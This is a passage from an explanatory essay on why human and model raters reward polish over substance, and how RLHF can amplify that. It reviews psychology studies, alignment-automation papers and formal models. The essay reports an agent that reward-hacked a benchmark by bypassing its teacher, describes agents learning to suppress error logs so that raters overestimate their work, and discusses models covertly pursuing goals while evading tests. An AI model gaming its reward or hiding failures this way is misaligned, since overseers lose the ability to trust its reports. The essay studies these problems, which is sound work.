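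The experts also checked each plan against a list of specific criteria, and they were lenient. They generally passed a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, and so passed 80% of the criteria for the trained model's plans and 74% for the original model's. The AI judges had instructions to fail a criterion if the relevant part of the plan was vague, flawed or poorly justified. They nearly always agreed when the experts failed a criterion, but each judge agreed with less than half of the experts' passes.

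Nobody knows which plans would have worked, so the stricter marking isn't necessarily more accurate. But it does require more checking. A reader can see at a glance that a plan mentions a possible source of bias. A lenient marker can stop there, without making the abstract judgment of whether the proposed experiment would deal with that bias.

### When waiting for the outcome is dangerous

A failed machine-learning experiment wastes time and money, but a mistaken verdict on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, could do much more harm. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a proposal to hand this research over to AI agents. They argue that developers could end up with a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no agent deliberately sabotaged the work.

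The argument depends on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A task can be fuzzy without being hard to supervise. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, for instance, but people recognise buses very well. Fuzzy tasks become hard to supervise when people's mistakes lean in the same direction.

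Bowkis and colleagues give two main examples from alignment research. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they test it in artificial settings and have to judge what the results imply about real ones. They also have to combine many such results into a single estimate of risk. Suppose ten experiments each have an even chance of missing a model that is covertly pursuing a goal of its own. All ten will miss it about once in 1,000 cases if they fail independently, but half the time if they share an assumption and fail together. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with any of the experiments and still underestimate the danger 500-fold.

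Training an agent on reviewers' approval would make its errors harder to find. The agent loses reward only for mistakes that reviewers catch, so it learns to avoid those. It may well make fewer errors in total, but the remaining ones will mostly be those that reviewers miss, so a clean review will be weaker evidence of how many are left. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make mistakes that people don't, and that experienced reviewers would not think to look for them.

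They draw on the history of science to support the claim that human judgment is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. The example shows that experts can be wrong together for decades, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers of alignment research are wrong. The second Stanford study comes closer to a measurement, though in a different field. Reviewers' scores for effectiveness fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ideas, so they erred in a consistent direction, particularly about the AI's work.

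The aether also gives grounds for optimism, because experiments eventually corrected the mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the case for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an April 2025 essay that Bowkis and colleagues cite. He distinguishes three kinds of work: work that people can score with a number, ordinary empirical science, and "conceptual research" such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating ordinary science, because new experiments test old interpretations and people can check mathematics step by step. They can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, and their disagreements persist. He considers much of alignment research empirical, so he is hopeful about automating it.

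The Stanford results are compatible with this view. Specialists overlooked weaknesses in a proposal that reviewers from a similar pool pointed out once there were experiments to look at, so the specialists were not simply incapable of recognising them. But this supports people's ability to evaluate research when they have results, and Bowkis and colleagues are worried about decisions that developers must make before the decisive result arrives. An overoptimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model, and the deployment itself would expose the error.

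Carlsmith extends this worry to the final safety assessment, which he considers partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgment of risk. He also notes that reviewers usually have good reason to think a colleague was trying to get the work right, but may lack such evidence about an AI system. He hopes AI agents could first do large amounts of empirical research that people can check, and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. Bowkis and colleagues respond to this general strategy by arguing that nobody can directly measure whether a method carries over to a harder task without some way to evaluate performance on that task. They treat this as an unsolved problem that may still have a solution.

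### Choosing problems that come with a score

In Anthropic's first experiments in automating alignment research, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). The company says it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which avoided the difficulty of judging plans in advance. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

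The experiment scored each of the agents' ideas, so nobody had to guess in advance which ones were good. People still had to interpret the scores. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry as reward hacking. The agents' best legitimate method also worked on tasks they had not seen, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

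In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published later in 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, that already had public benchmarks. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, they chose such problems partly so that they could judge methods by benchmark scores instead of relying on fallible reviewers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 improved the scores on all ten, and the gains carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to larger models.

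This project also tested plans made by people. Twenty-eight researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, spent up to eight hours proposing methods for seven of the ten problems. Chen and colleagues implemented and scored every proposal. For three of the seven problems, no human proposal improved every benchmark while preserving the model's general abilities. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the human proposals closed an average of 20% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 85% for the agents' methods.

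The agents could test and revise their methods while the researchers had to submit theirs untried, so this isn't a fair contest between people and AI. But the restriction helps show how well experts can judge a plan in advance. The researchers were specialists proposing solutions to problems they had published on, and many of their plans failed when someone carried them out. The agents could do well without being better judges of untested plans, because they could try about 150 methods on a problem and keep the one with the highest score.

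Using a benchmark still requires human judgment, but at an earlier stage. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses by hand to decide whether it was suitable. They warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that some failures are too new or too rare to have benchmarks.

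## Why do raters lean on what is easy to see?

Most plans and answers don't come with a benchmark, so a person has to judge them. Psychologists have described three habits that could bias that judgment toward surface features. People answer an easier question than the one asked, let an overall impression influence every separate score, and skip checks that take time. These habits often occur together, but they would lead to different mistakes.

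### Answering an easier question

*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) describes attribute substitution, in which a person who is asked about a property that is hard to assess instead reports a related one that comes to mind immediately.

*Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman's Nobel lecture (2002), describes a strict test in which participants read a sketch of Tom W., a fictitious graduate student who liked order and tidy systems. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The researchers had told this third group that the sketch came from personality tests of doubtful validity, so its members should have relied mostly on the size of each field. Tom resembled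 students in the smaller fields (resemblance and size correlated at −0.65), so a sensible ranking by likelihood should have run roughly opposite to the ranking by resemblance. Instead, the likelihood and resemblance rankings correlated at 0.97.

Kahneman finds it implausible that students with their training took "likely" to mean "similar". He thinks they didn't notice that they had answered a different question. An easy answer comes to mind quickly and people feel confident in it, so they have little reason to doubt it.

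If raters of AI outputs do the same, one group's ratings of whether plans will work should closely match another group's ratings of how professional the plans look, even when appearance predicts success poorly. The raters should also feel confident and agree with one another, because they all notice the same things. The seven people who chose the hospital's tidy Plan A would sincerely say they had judged its chances of success.

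Kahneman also describes cases in which people report an average when the question calls for a total. In one experiment, people offered $33 for a 24-piece dinner set in good condition. Others offered $23 for a set with the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, nine of them broken. People who saw both sets offered more for the larger one.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found something similar in people's judgments of summaries. A summary is usually defined as faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. They had five language models check each sentence separately, then compared the results with people's verdicts on whole summaries. On two of four benchmarks, the average sentence score consistently matched people's verdicts better than the strict rule did. The other two gave mixed results. On one of the first two, 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful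 contained a sentence that all five models rejected. A manual check of 28 such sentences confirmed 22 as errors.

As with summaries, one bad step can ruin a plan whose other steps are fine. A rater who averages over the steps will pass Plan A. Comparing it with Plan B may help less than comparing the two dinner sets did, because the fault in Plan A is harder to see than the broken plates were.

### One impression, many scores

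Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology lecturer who spoke English with a pronounced accent. Half saw him answer questions warmly and respectfully, while the rest saw him answer the same questions coldly and with evident distrust of his students. The students rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale, averaging 5.48 after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one.

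The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but nearly all of the cold group found it irritating. To check that he hadn't just smiled more in one version, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions, though the silent interviews couldn't test for differences in his accent.

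Most students denied that their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold interview got the influence backwards and believed that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

A rater who likes an answer for its layout should, by the same process, also rate it higher for accuracy and safety. Splitting an overall score into separate criteria would then produce several scores that reflect one impression, and asking raters for their reasons wouldn't reveal this. But Nisbett and Wilson point out that correlated scores don't prove a halo, because good qualities can occur together. In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) collected ratings of AI summaries in eight languages. In each language, the model that ranked higher for coherence also ranked higher for completeness. They suggest a halo effect as the explanation, but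 one model may have been better at both.

Experiments that hold the work constant are more informative. Forgas (2011), in *She just doesn't look like a philosopher*, cites one in which teachers graded the same compositions higher when the writer was called David or Michael than when he was called Elmer or Hubert. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tried a similar manipulation with AI. Each of their 162 participants read a page that described a model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one, then completed three tasks with that model. The six models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

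People who read a description that led them to expect a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for those led to expect a weaker one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but didn't close. The description made no difference to the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5. Changes in people's impressions were related to whether the model had met their expectations, not to how good the work was. However, the participants rated a model they had read about, not individual answers. When raters see unlabelled answers, any halo effect has to come from the answer itself, perhaps from its fluency or layout.

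### Skipping the check

People often accept a plausible answer even when checking it would take seconds. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Kahneman reports that half of 93 Princeton students and 56% of 293 University of Michigan students got the answer wrong. Time pressure makes people less likely to catch a mistake.

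Expertise doesn't reliably stop people from leaning on what is easy to see. Kahneman and Frederick recall a 1969 survey of 84 people at meetings of mathematical psychologists, including several who had written statistics textbooks. The respondents trusted small samples too much, although most could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation.

Checking an AI model's output usually takes much longer than noticing its surface features. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowd workers £0.60 to check a pair of outputs for errors. Median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, workers were supposed to read the prompt and both responses, look for at least seven kinds of error, and check any facts on Wikipedia or Google. Because the pay per pair was fixed, a worker who looked up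 every fact would have earned less per hour.

If raters are saving effort, they should miss the errors that take longest to find and do better with more time or pay. But saving effort doesn't explain the direction of their mistakes, since someone who skips a check could guess at random. Attribute substitution explains the direction, because raters judge something easier in place of the check they skipped. Unlike either of these, a halo effect can also distort scores for things that need no checking.

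### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues wanted to know what a single quality score captures. They had four language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added the reference texts that came with the datasets. One group of crowd workers marked 900 of these outputs for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
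- exceeding a chatbot's scope, for instance by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring formatting requirements
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important.

Raters' agreement on errors, measured by AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factuality to 0.94 for refusal. A refusal is obvious, while a factual error takes work to find, so this fairly directly supports the idea that raters agree more on what they can easily see. But the evidence comes from one group of raters and one statistic, and AC1 runs high when most answers are "no", so even 0.64 doesn't show that the raters were finding the same factual errors.

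Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusal lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, and four types that occurred in under 1% of outputs had no measurable effect. The low weight on factuality may be partly an artefact, because the calculation used errors marked by crowd workers. If those marks were unreliable, factuality would appear to matter less than it did.

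Some items included an output that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers scored this misplaced output lower than the one it was paired with more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The mismatch didn't affect their ratings for repetition, refusal or formatting.

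Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect, in which people guess at qualities they know little about, from a strong one, which changes how people judge qualities they can assess well. The misplaced outputs fit the weak version better. The weak version is hard to distinguish from saving effort, since in both cases raters rely on a general impression instead of checking.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. The crowd workers saw the 1,500 outputs but not the instructions. Because the instructions could change the number of real errors, the researchers also labelled 300 of the outputs themselves. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24% of outputs.

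| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers marked the most errors in the cautious outputs and the fewest in the assertive ones. By the researchers' labels, the assertive outputs contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones. The exact rates are uncertain, since the researchers acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased, and the 300 outputs included only about 60 of each of the five kinds. But the rate at which crowd workers marked errors was 22 percentage points below the researchers' rate for assertive outputs, and only 5 points below for cautious ones.

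An assertive tone also seems to have kept crowd workers from noticing repetition, which can be spotted without checking anything outside the text. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive outputs, while the crowd workers found it in 1.2%. That looks more like the strong halo, though workers who skimmed would also have missed some repetition.

Separate groups rated assertiveness and overall quality, and the two correlated at 0.68. Complexity and quality correlated at 0.53. These correlations don't show what causes what. Raters may reward an assertive tone, but they may also rate an answer as more assertive because it is good for other reasons. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause. Asking for assertiveness raised quality scores slightly, and the cautious outputs scored worst. But the instructions changed more than tone, since cautious outputs also tended to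 be shorter and make fewer factual claims.

Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the models' training also differed in other ways.

Raters are also influenced by what they have just been thinking about. Overall scores from workers who had checked for errors were more closely related to the errors than scores from people who hadn't looked for any. Kahneman describes a similar effect among students who were asked how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the previous month. Their answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but correlated at 0.66 when the dating question came first.

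### Votes on newer models

The models in the Hosking study are long out of date. If newer models make fewer and subtler errors, raters have less to find, but each error takes longer to check. Recent studies confirm that surface features still correlate with approval, but none has repeated the central experiment, which varied tone and checked the facts.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. After accounting for which model wrote each answer and for other measured features, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and one with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds. These effects are modest, enough to raise an even chance to about 53% or 54%. The association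 with bold text was much weaker when users had continued the conversation for several turns. These users may have read more closely, but the comparison can't show that because users chose whether to continue.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 AI responses in late 2023. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average. The survey didn't ask about length. Yet among answers to the same prompt, length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature measured, with ratings 5.6 points higher out of 100 for each standard deviation of length. Participants also saw longer answers as more factual, but the density of numbers and names had almost no relation to how factual an answer seemed to them.

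Attribute substitution would produce this pattern, but nobody checked the answers, and the longer ones may have been more informative. Some of the preference for length was also deliberate, since people whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when they rated other conversations.

Smaller studies found similar habits. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to rate dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also merged several criteria into a few general verdicts. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of stories, including some by GPT-5, and found that readers' preferences were associated with differences in average sentence length. But sentence length is part of a story's style, so preferring one length to another isn't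 a mistake.

### When polish is good evidence

Raters who use surface features may be behaving sensibly. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the example of judging a mountain's distance by how blurred it looks. The rule has some validity, because distant objects do look less sharp. Polish can be a similar cue, since someone who takes care over the headings has often been careful with the contents too. In the forecasting tournaments, people who wrote longer rationales tended to perform better. Hosking and colleagues' own labels show fewer factual errors in complex outputs than in simple ones.

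The French votes also give this argument some support. Adjusting for style and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with external benchmarks, they found no evidence that it measured capability better. They warn that controlling for length can remove information about quality, because a longer answer may be more complete. A quick look may also be the better choice when checking takes an hour and a wrong verdict does little harm.

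Judging by polish works only if polish and quality still go together in the outputs that raters see. Suppose people write 100 pairs of plans. Only one plan in each pair would work, and in 70 pairs it is the tidier one. A rater who always picks the tidier plan is right 70% of the time without reading either. Now suppose an AI model writes the plans and formats good and bad ones equally well. The workable plan is then the tidier one in only about 50 pairs, so the same rule is right about half the time. The task looks the same to the rater, because one plan in each pair is still a little tidier than the other.

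AI models make this more likely because they can easily polish any content. Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer AI-polished versions of scientific texts, especially for clarity and excitement, though some had generally negative views of AI writing. They may have been right about clarity, but their preference is little evidence of the quality of the science. People may keep using a cue even when they know it has become unreliable. Kahneman says that people judging a mountain's distance know when the day is hazy, but most still fail to correct for it.

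Raters can also take an informative cue to mean the opposite of what it indicates. In the Hosking experiment, cautious outputs tended to have fewer factual errors, but crowd workers marked more errors in them. Using tone as evidence would have been reasonable if the workers had trusted the cautious outputs more.

Even a cue that helps the rater may be of little use to the developer, who asks people for judgments that a program can't make. If ten raters infer that a plan is sound because it is tidy, their votes give the developer only one piece of evidence, which a program could have collected by counting headings and words. Training can then destroy the link between tidiness and soundness that made the inference reasonable, because a model rewarded for tidiness can add headings without improving the plan.

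## How does unreliable judgment become a reward for surface features?

A simple mathematical model, with illustrative numbers, can show how poor judgment of quality turns into a reward for polish. Each plan has a true quality, A, and a degree of polish, S. Across the plans that raters see, A and S each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ (rho). A rater who studies a plan forms an impression, P, of its quality, which equals A plus a random error with variance v. The reliability of these impressions is 1/(1 + v), which is also the expected correlation between two raters' impressions of the same plans. Every rater sees S exactly, because polish takes no study to judge.

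### Disagreement alone is not enough

Suppose every rater gives their impression of a plan's quality four times as much weight as its polish, however unreliable that impression is. Raters who make large errors will often disagree, but their errors favour the plainer plan as often as the more polished one. The votes become harder to predict, so a reward model trained on them gives plans scores that are closer together. If the noise halves the weight on quality in those scores, it also halves the weight on polish, so the ratio stays at four to one.

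Halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the KL penalty coefficient β. Training moves the policy in the same direction but less far, and the developer can compensate by lowering β. Low agreement therefore can't make the policy favor polish by itself. That happens only if the raters or the reward model give polish more relative weight when quality is hard to judge.

### A rater who treats polish as evidence

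Raters do this if they sensibly use polish as a clue to quality. Take a rater who wants the best possible estimate of A. Polish alone predicts a quality of ρS, with a remaining variance of 1 − ρ². After studying the plan, the rater moves from that first guess toward the impression P by a fraction K:

estimate = ρS + K(P − ρS) = K × P + ρ(1 − K) × S, where K = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + v)

The noisier the impression, the smaller K becomes, and the more of the first guess survives. With ρ = 0.5, the weights are:

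| Reliability of impressions | Weight on perceived quality | Weight on polish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Polish counts for more than the rater's own reading of the plan when reliability is below 0.4. Reliability can be that low in practice, since the grades of two readers in the 1961 essay study typically correlated at 0.31.

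It is reasonable for the rater to consider polish, because doing so makes the estimate of quality more accurate. When the rater's judgment has a reliability of 0.3, the estimate accounts for 43% of the variation in quality, compared with 30% for a rater who ignores polish.

The ρ in the formula is the correlation the rater believes exists, which may be wrong. If the rater believes it is zero, the lean toward polish disappears. If the rater believes it is 0.5 when there is no correlation, the rater gives polish the same weight as before, with no gain in accuracy. Something like this may have happened in the forecasting tournaments, where ratings followed length closely although length had almost no relation to accuracy.

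### Averaging removes the noise and keeps the lean

Developers pool many verdicts, which cancels the raters' independent errors. When reliability is 0.3, true quality still has a weight of 0.24 in the pooled verdict, and polish has a weight of 0.38. The pooled verdict correlates at 0.80 with quality and 0.92 with polish.

| Number of raters averaged | Correlation with quality, raters using polish | Correlation with quality, raters ignoring polish |
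|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Very many | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A single rater judges better by taking polish into account, but a panel of three or more judges better if every member ignores it. Each member reads the plan separately, but they all see the same headings, so the panel counts that one piece of evidence several times. The right-hand column is optimistic because real raters share some of their errors, which averaging can't remove.

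Polish also makes the raters look more reliable than they are to a developer who measures only how well their final verdicts agree. Their impressions of quality correlate at only 0.30, but their verdicts correlate at 0.68 because they all used polish as a cue.

### The same problem inside the reward model

Now suppose the raters judge quality perfectly, but the reward model can measure it only with error. A language model can detect length and headings easily, but the danger of a Friday switch-off is much harder to detect. Predicting the raters' verdicts from a noisy measure of quality and an exact measure of polish gives the same two weights as before, K and ρ(1 − K). At a reliability of 0.3, the reward model gives more weight to polish than to its measure of quality, even though no rater cared about polish.

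Statisticians call this the errors-in-variables problem. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates it with simulated figures for ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 simulated days they correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Ice cream sales still predicted deaths because they reflected some of the heat that the ratings had missed. Across 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales falsely appeared to matter 92% of the time.

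More data alone doesn't help. Westfall and Yarkoni show that, other things equal, a larger sample makes the false conclusion more likely, because it measures the misplaced credit more precisely. Similarly, a developer who collects more comparisons will get a more precise estimate of the wrong weights, unless the extra data also help the reward model recognise quality.

Errors by the raters and the reward model compound. If each assesses quality with a reliability of 0.3, and their errors are independent, the final weights are about 0.06 on quality and 0.47 on polish. Polish then gets about eight times the weight of quality, even though each source alone gives it only about one and a half times the weight. How far real reward models behave like this is an empirical question that depends on how well they detect substance.

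### Polish is also cheaper

Training can change some features of a policy's outputs more easily than others. A model can learn to add a table long before it learns to foresee what happens on Monday morning if the bookings haven't copied across. Let a be the gain in quality and s the gain in polish, and suppose the total difficulty of learning them is (4a² + s²)/2, so that a gain in quality is four times as hard to learn as an equal gain in polish. Difficulty includes anything that makes a change hard to learn, such as the amount of training it needs.

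The policy does best by increasing each property until the penalty for a small further increase equals the reward it adds. That gives a = (weight on quality)/4 and s = (weight on polish).

| Reliability of impressions | Gain in quality | Gain in polish | Rise in the raters' average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

The policy improves quality about 3.4 times as much as polish when raters are reliable, but it improves polish about 6 times as much as quality when they are unreliable. The average rating rises by a similar amount in both cases, so a developer watching only the ratings would see little difference. However, the unreliable raters believe quality has improved more than two and a half times as much as it has.

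The factor of four is arbitrary. Even if both gains were equally hard to achieve, unreliable judgment would shift the ratio in this example from about 13 to 1 in favour of quality to 1.6 to 1 in favour of polish. The difference in difficulty makes the result more lopsided.

### Teachers, builders and bonuses

Economists had studied the same problem in human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) examined what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would focus on the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

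In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer chooses how much to pay for each measured result. If the employer can measure only basic skills and the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

bonus = (value of basic skills) − (value of thinking skills) × (thinking effort displaced by each unit of effort on basic skills)

Suppose a unit of effort on basic skills is worth 1 and a unit on thinking skills is worth 1.5. If each unit spent on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking skills, the best bonus for basic skills is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If a unit of effort on thinking skills is worth 2, the best bonus is zero. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the displacement is negative and the employer should pay a bonus of more than 1.

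Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result about a builder renovating a house. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. If the builder can move effort freely between speed and care, the client should pay a fixed wage with no bonus for speed. The result assumes the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the client wishes.

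The policy's cost formula doesn't account for polish displacing substance. When that happens, as when a timeline table takes up the space a plan needed for its fallback steps, rewarding polish can leave quality lower than it was before training. The economic model also differs from standard RLHF in that the employer who sets the reward knows what the measure misses and lowers the bonus to allow for it. Standard RLHF has no such step, because the reward is whatever best predicts the votes.

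Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI training. They prove that an AI agent with limited resources will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation leaves out, and they conclude that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The theorem assumes that some aspects of quality don't affect the score, and it gives the direction of the error but not its size. They acknowledge that effort on a scored aspect can also improve a related unscored one. They argue that a single overall score must lose most of the information about quality, but one number is enough to guide training correctly if it gives every aspect its proper weight. Those weights are hard to get right when people can't judge some of the aspects.

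### How optimisation breaks the link

A policy rewarded for polish can add it without the care that usually accompanies it in human plans. Suppose polish and quality each have a variance of 1 in human plans, with a correlation of 0.5. If training then adds polish that is unrelated to quality and has a variance of 3, the correlation falls to 0.25. An extra point of polish, which used to predict half a point of quality, now predicts an eighth. A reward model trained on the old plans will still reward each extra point of polish as if it predicted half a point of quality.

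Tidier plans will still tend to be better if training only changes how often the policy writes each kind of plan it already wrote. With normally distributed A and S, a reliability of 0.3 and β = 1, the exact solution raises average quality by 0.43 and average polish by 0.50, and leaves their correlation at 0.5. The link between polish and quality breaks when the policy learns to produce outputs that were rare before training and have a lot of polish but little quality.

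That distinction is central to the definition of reward hacking proposed in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). A proxy reward must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys, which correlate in ordinary driving. The optimised self-driving cars blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved quickly while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. By this definition, the policy that gained 0.06 in quality and 0.38 in polish was not reward hacking, because quality still rose.

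Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a minimum for the true gain, with both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) )

Here r is the starting correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. The pooled verdict at a reliability of 0.3 had a correlation of 0.80 with quality. If training raises that verdict by one standard deviation with a χ² of 1.7, quality must have risen by at least 0.27 standard deviations. If the same rise came with a χ² of 4, quality may have fallen by up to 0.25 standard deviations.

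They tested the idea on RLHF, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting policy scored 16.37 on the large model. Optimising the small model with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy lowered the score to 9.16. With the usual KL penalty the score was 16.81, and with a χ² penalty it was 16.94. The large reward model is itself only a proxy for what people want, and they found that a policy could hack it too.

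### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far the raters have seen the whole plan and judged it imperfectly. When AI agents carry out tasks, raters may see only a log or a final message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. The rater in its model forms a belief about what happened from partial observations, and prefers whichever run seems better on average under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the policy to maximise how good its work looks.

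One of their examples is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second package, CUDA. It can log any errors or suppress them. Success at both is worth 11 points, stopping after the driver is worth 1, and a logged failure is worth −4. A hidden failure is worse by a further penalty, set here at 5 points, making it −9. The rater can't tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop early, since both leave a log that mentions only the driver. If the second installation works half the time, the averages are:

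| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if the rater suspects a hidden failure 20% of the time | Apparent value if the rater suspects one 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The trusting rater's feedback trains the agent to hide errors. In general, this happens when the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + penalty), which is 50% here. The absence of error messages in a log is a surface feature, because anyone can see it without checking whether the software works.

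Making the rater more suspicious fixes this example but can cause a different problem. If CUDA installs successfully only 20% of the time, trying it is worth −1 on average and the agent should stop after the driver. The suspicious rater still scores the short log at −7, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail, because its failure would be visible.

Lang and colleagues define two problems. In "deceptive inflation", the policy looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. In "overjustification", the policy gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less. Neither definition requires intent to deceive. Their main theorem covers cases in which each situation always produces the same observation. In these cases, if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it must show at least one of the two problems compared with the truly best policy.

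A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The policy that RLHF selects looks at least as good as the best policy but is actually worse, so this difference must be larger for the selected policy than for the best one. The selected policy must therefore have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation.

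Developers can make better use of the same feedback if they know what the rater believes. In four tests with simulated raters, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck, since the feedback was consistent with more than one answer. They also construct a case in which no pattern of choices by the rater would lead standard RLHF to the best policy, because two different outcomes look identical.

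### What each model assumes

| Model | Main assumptions | When the distortion disappears |
|---|---|---|
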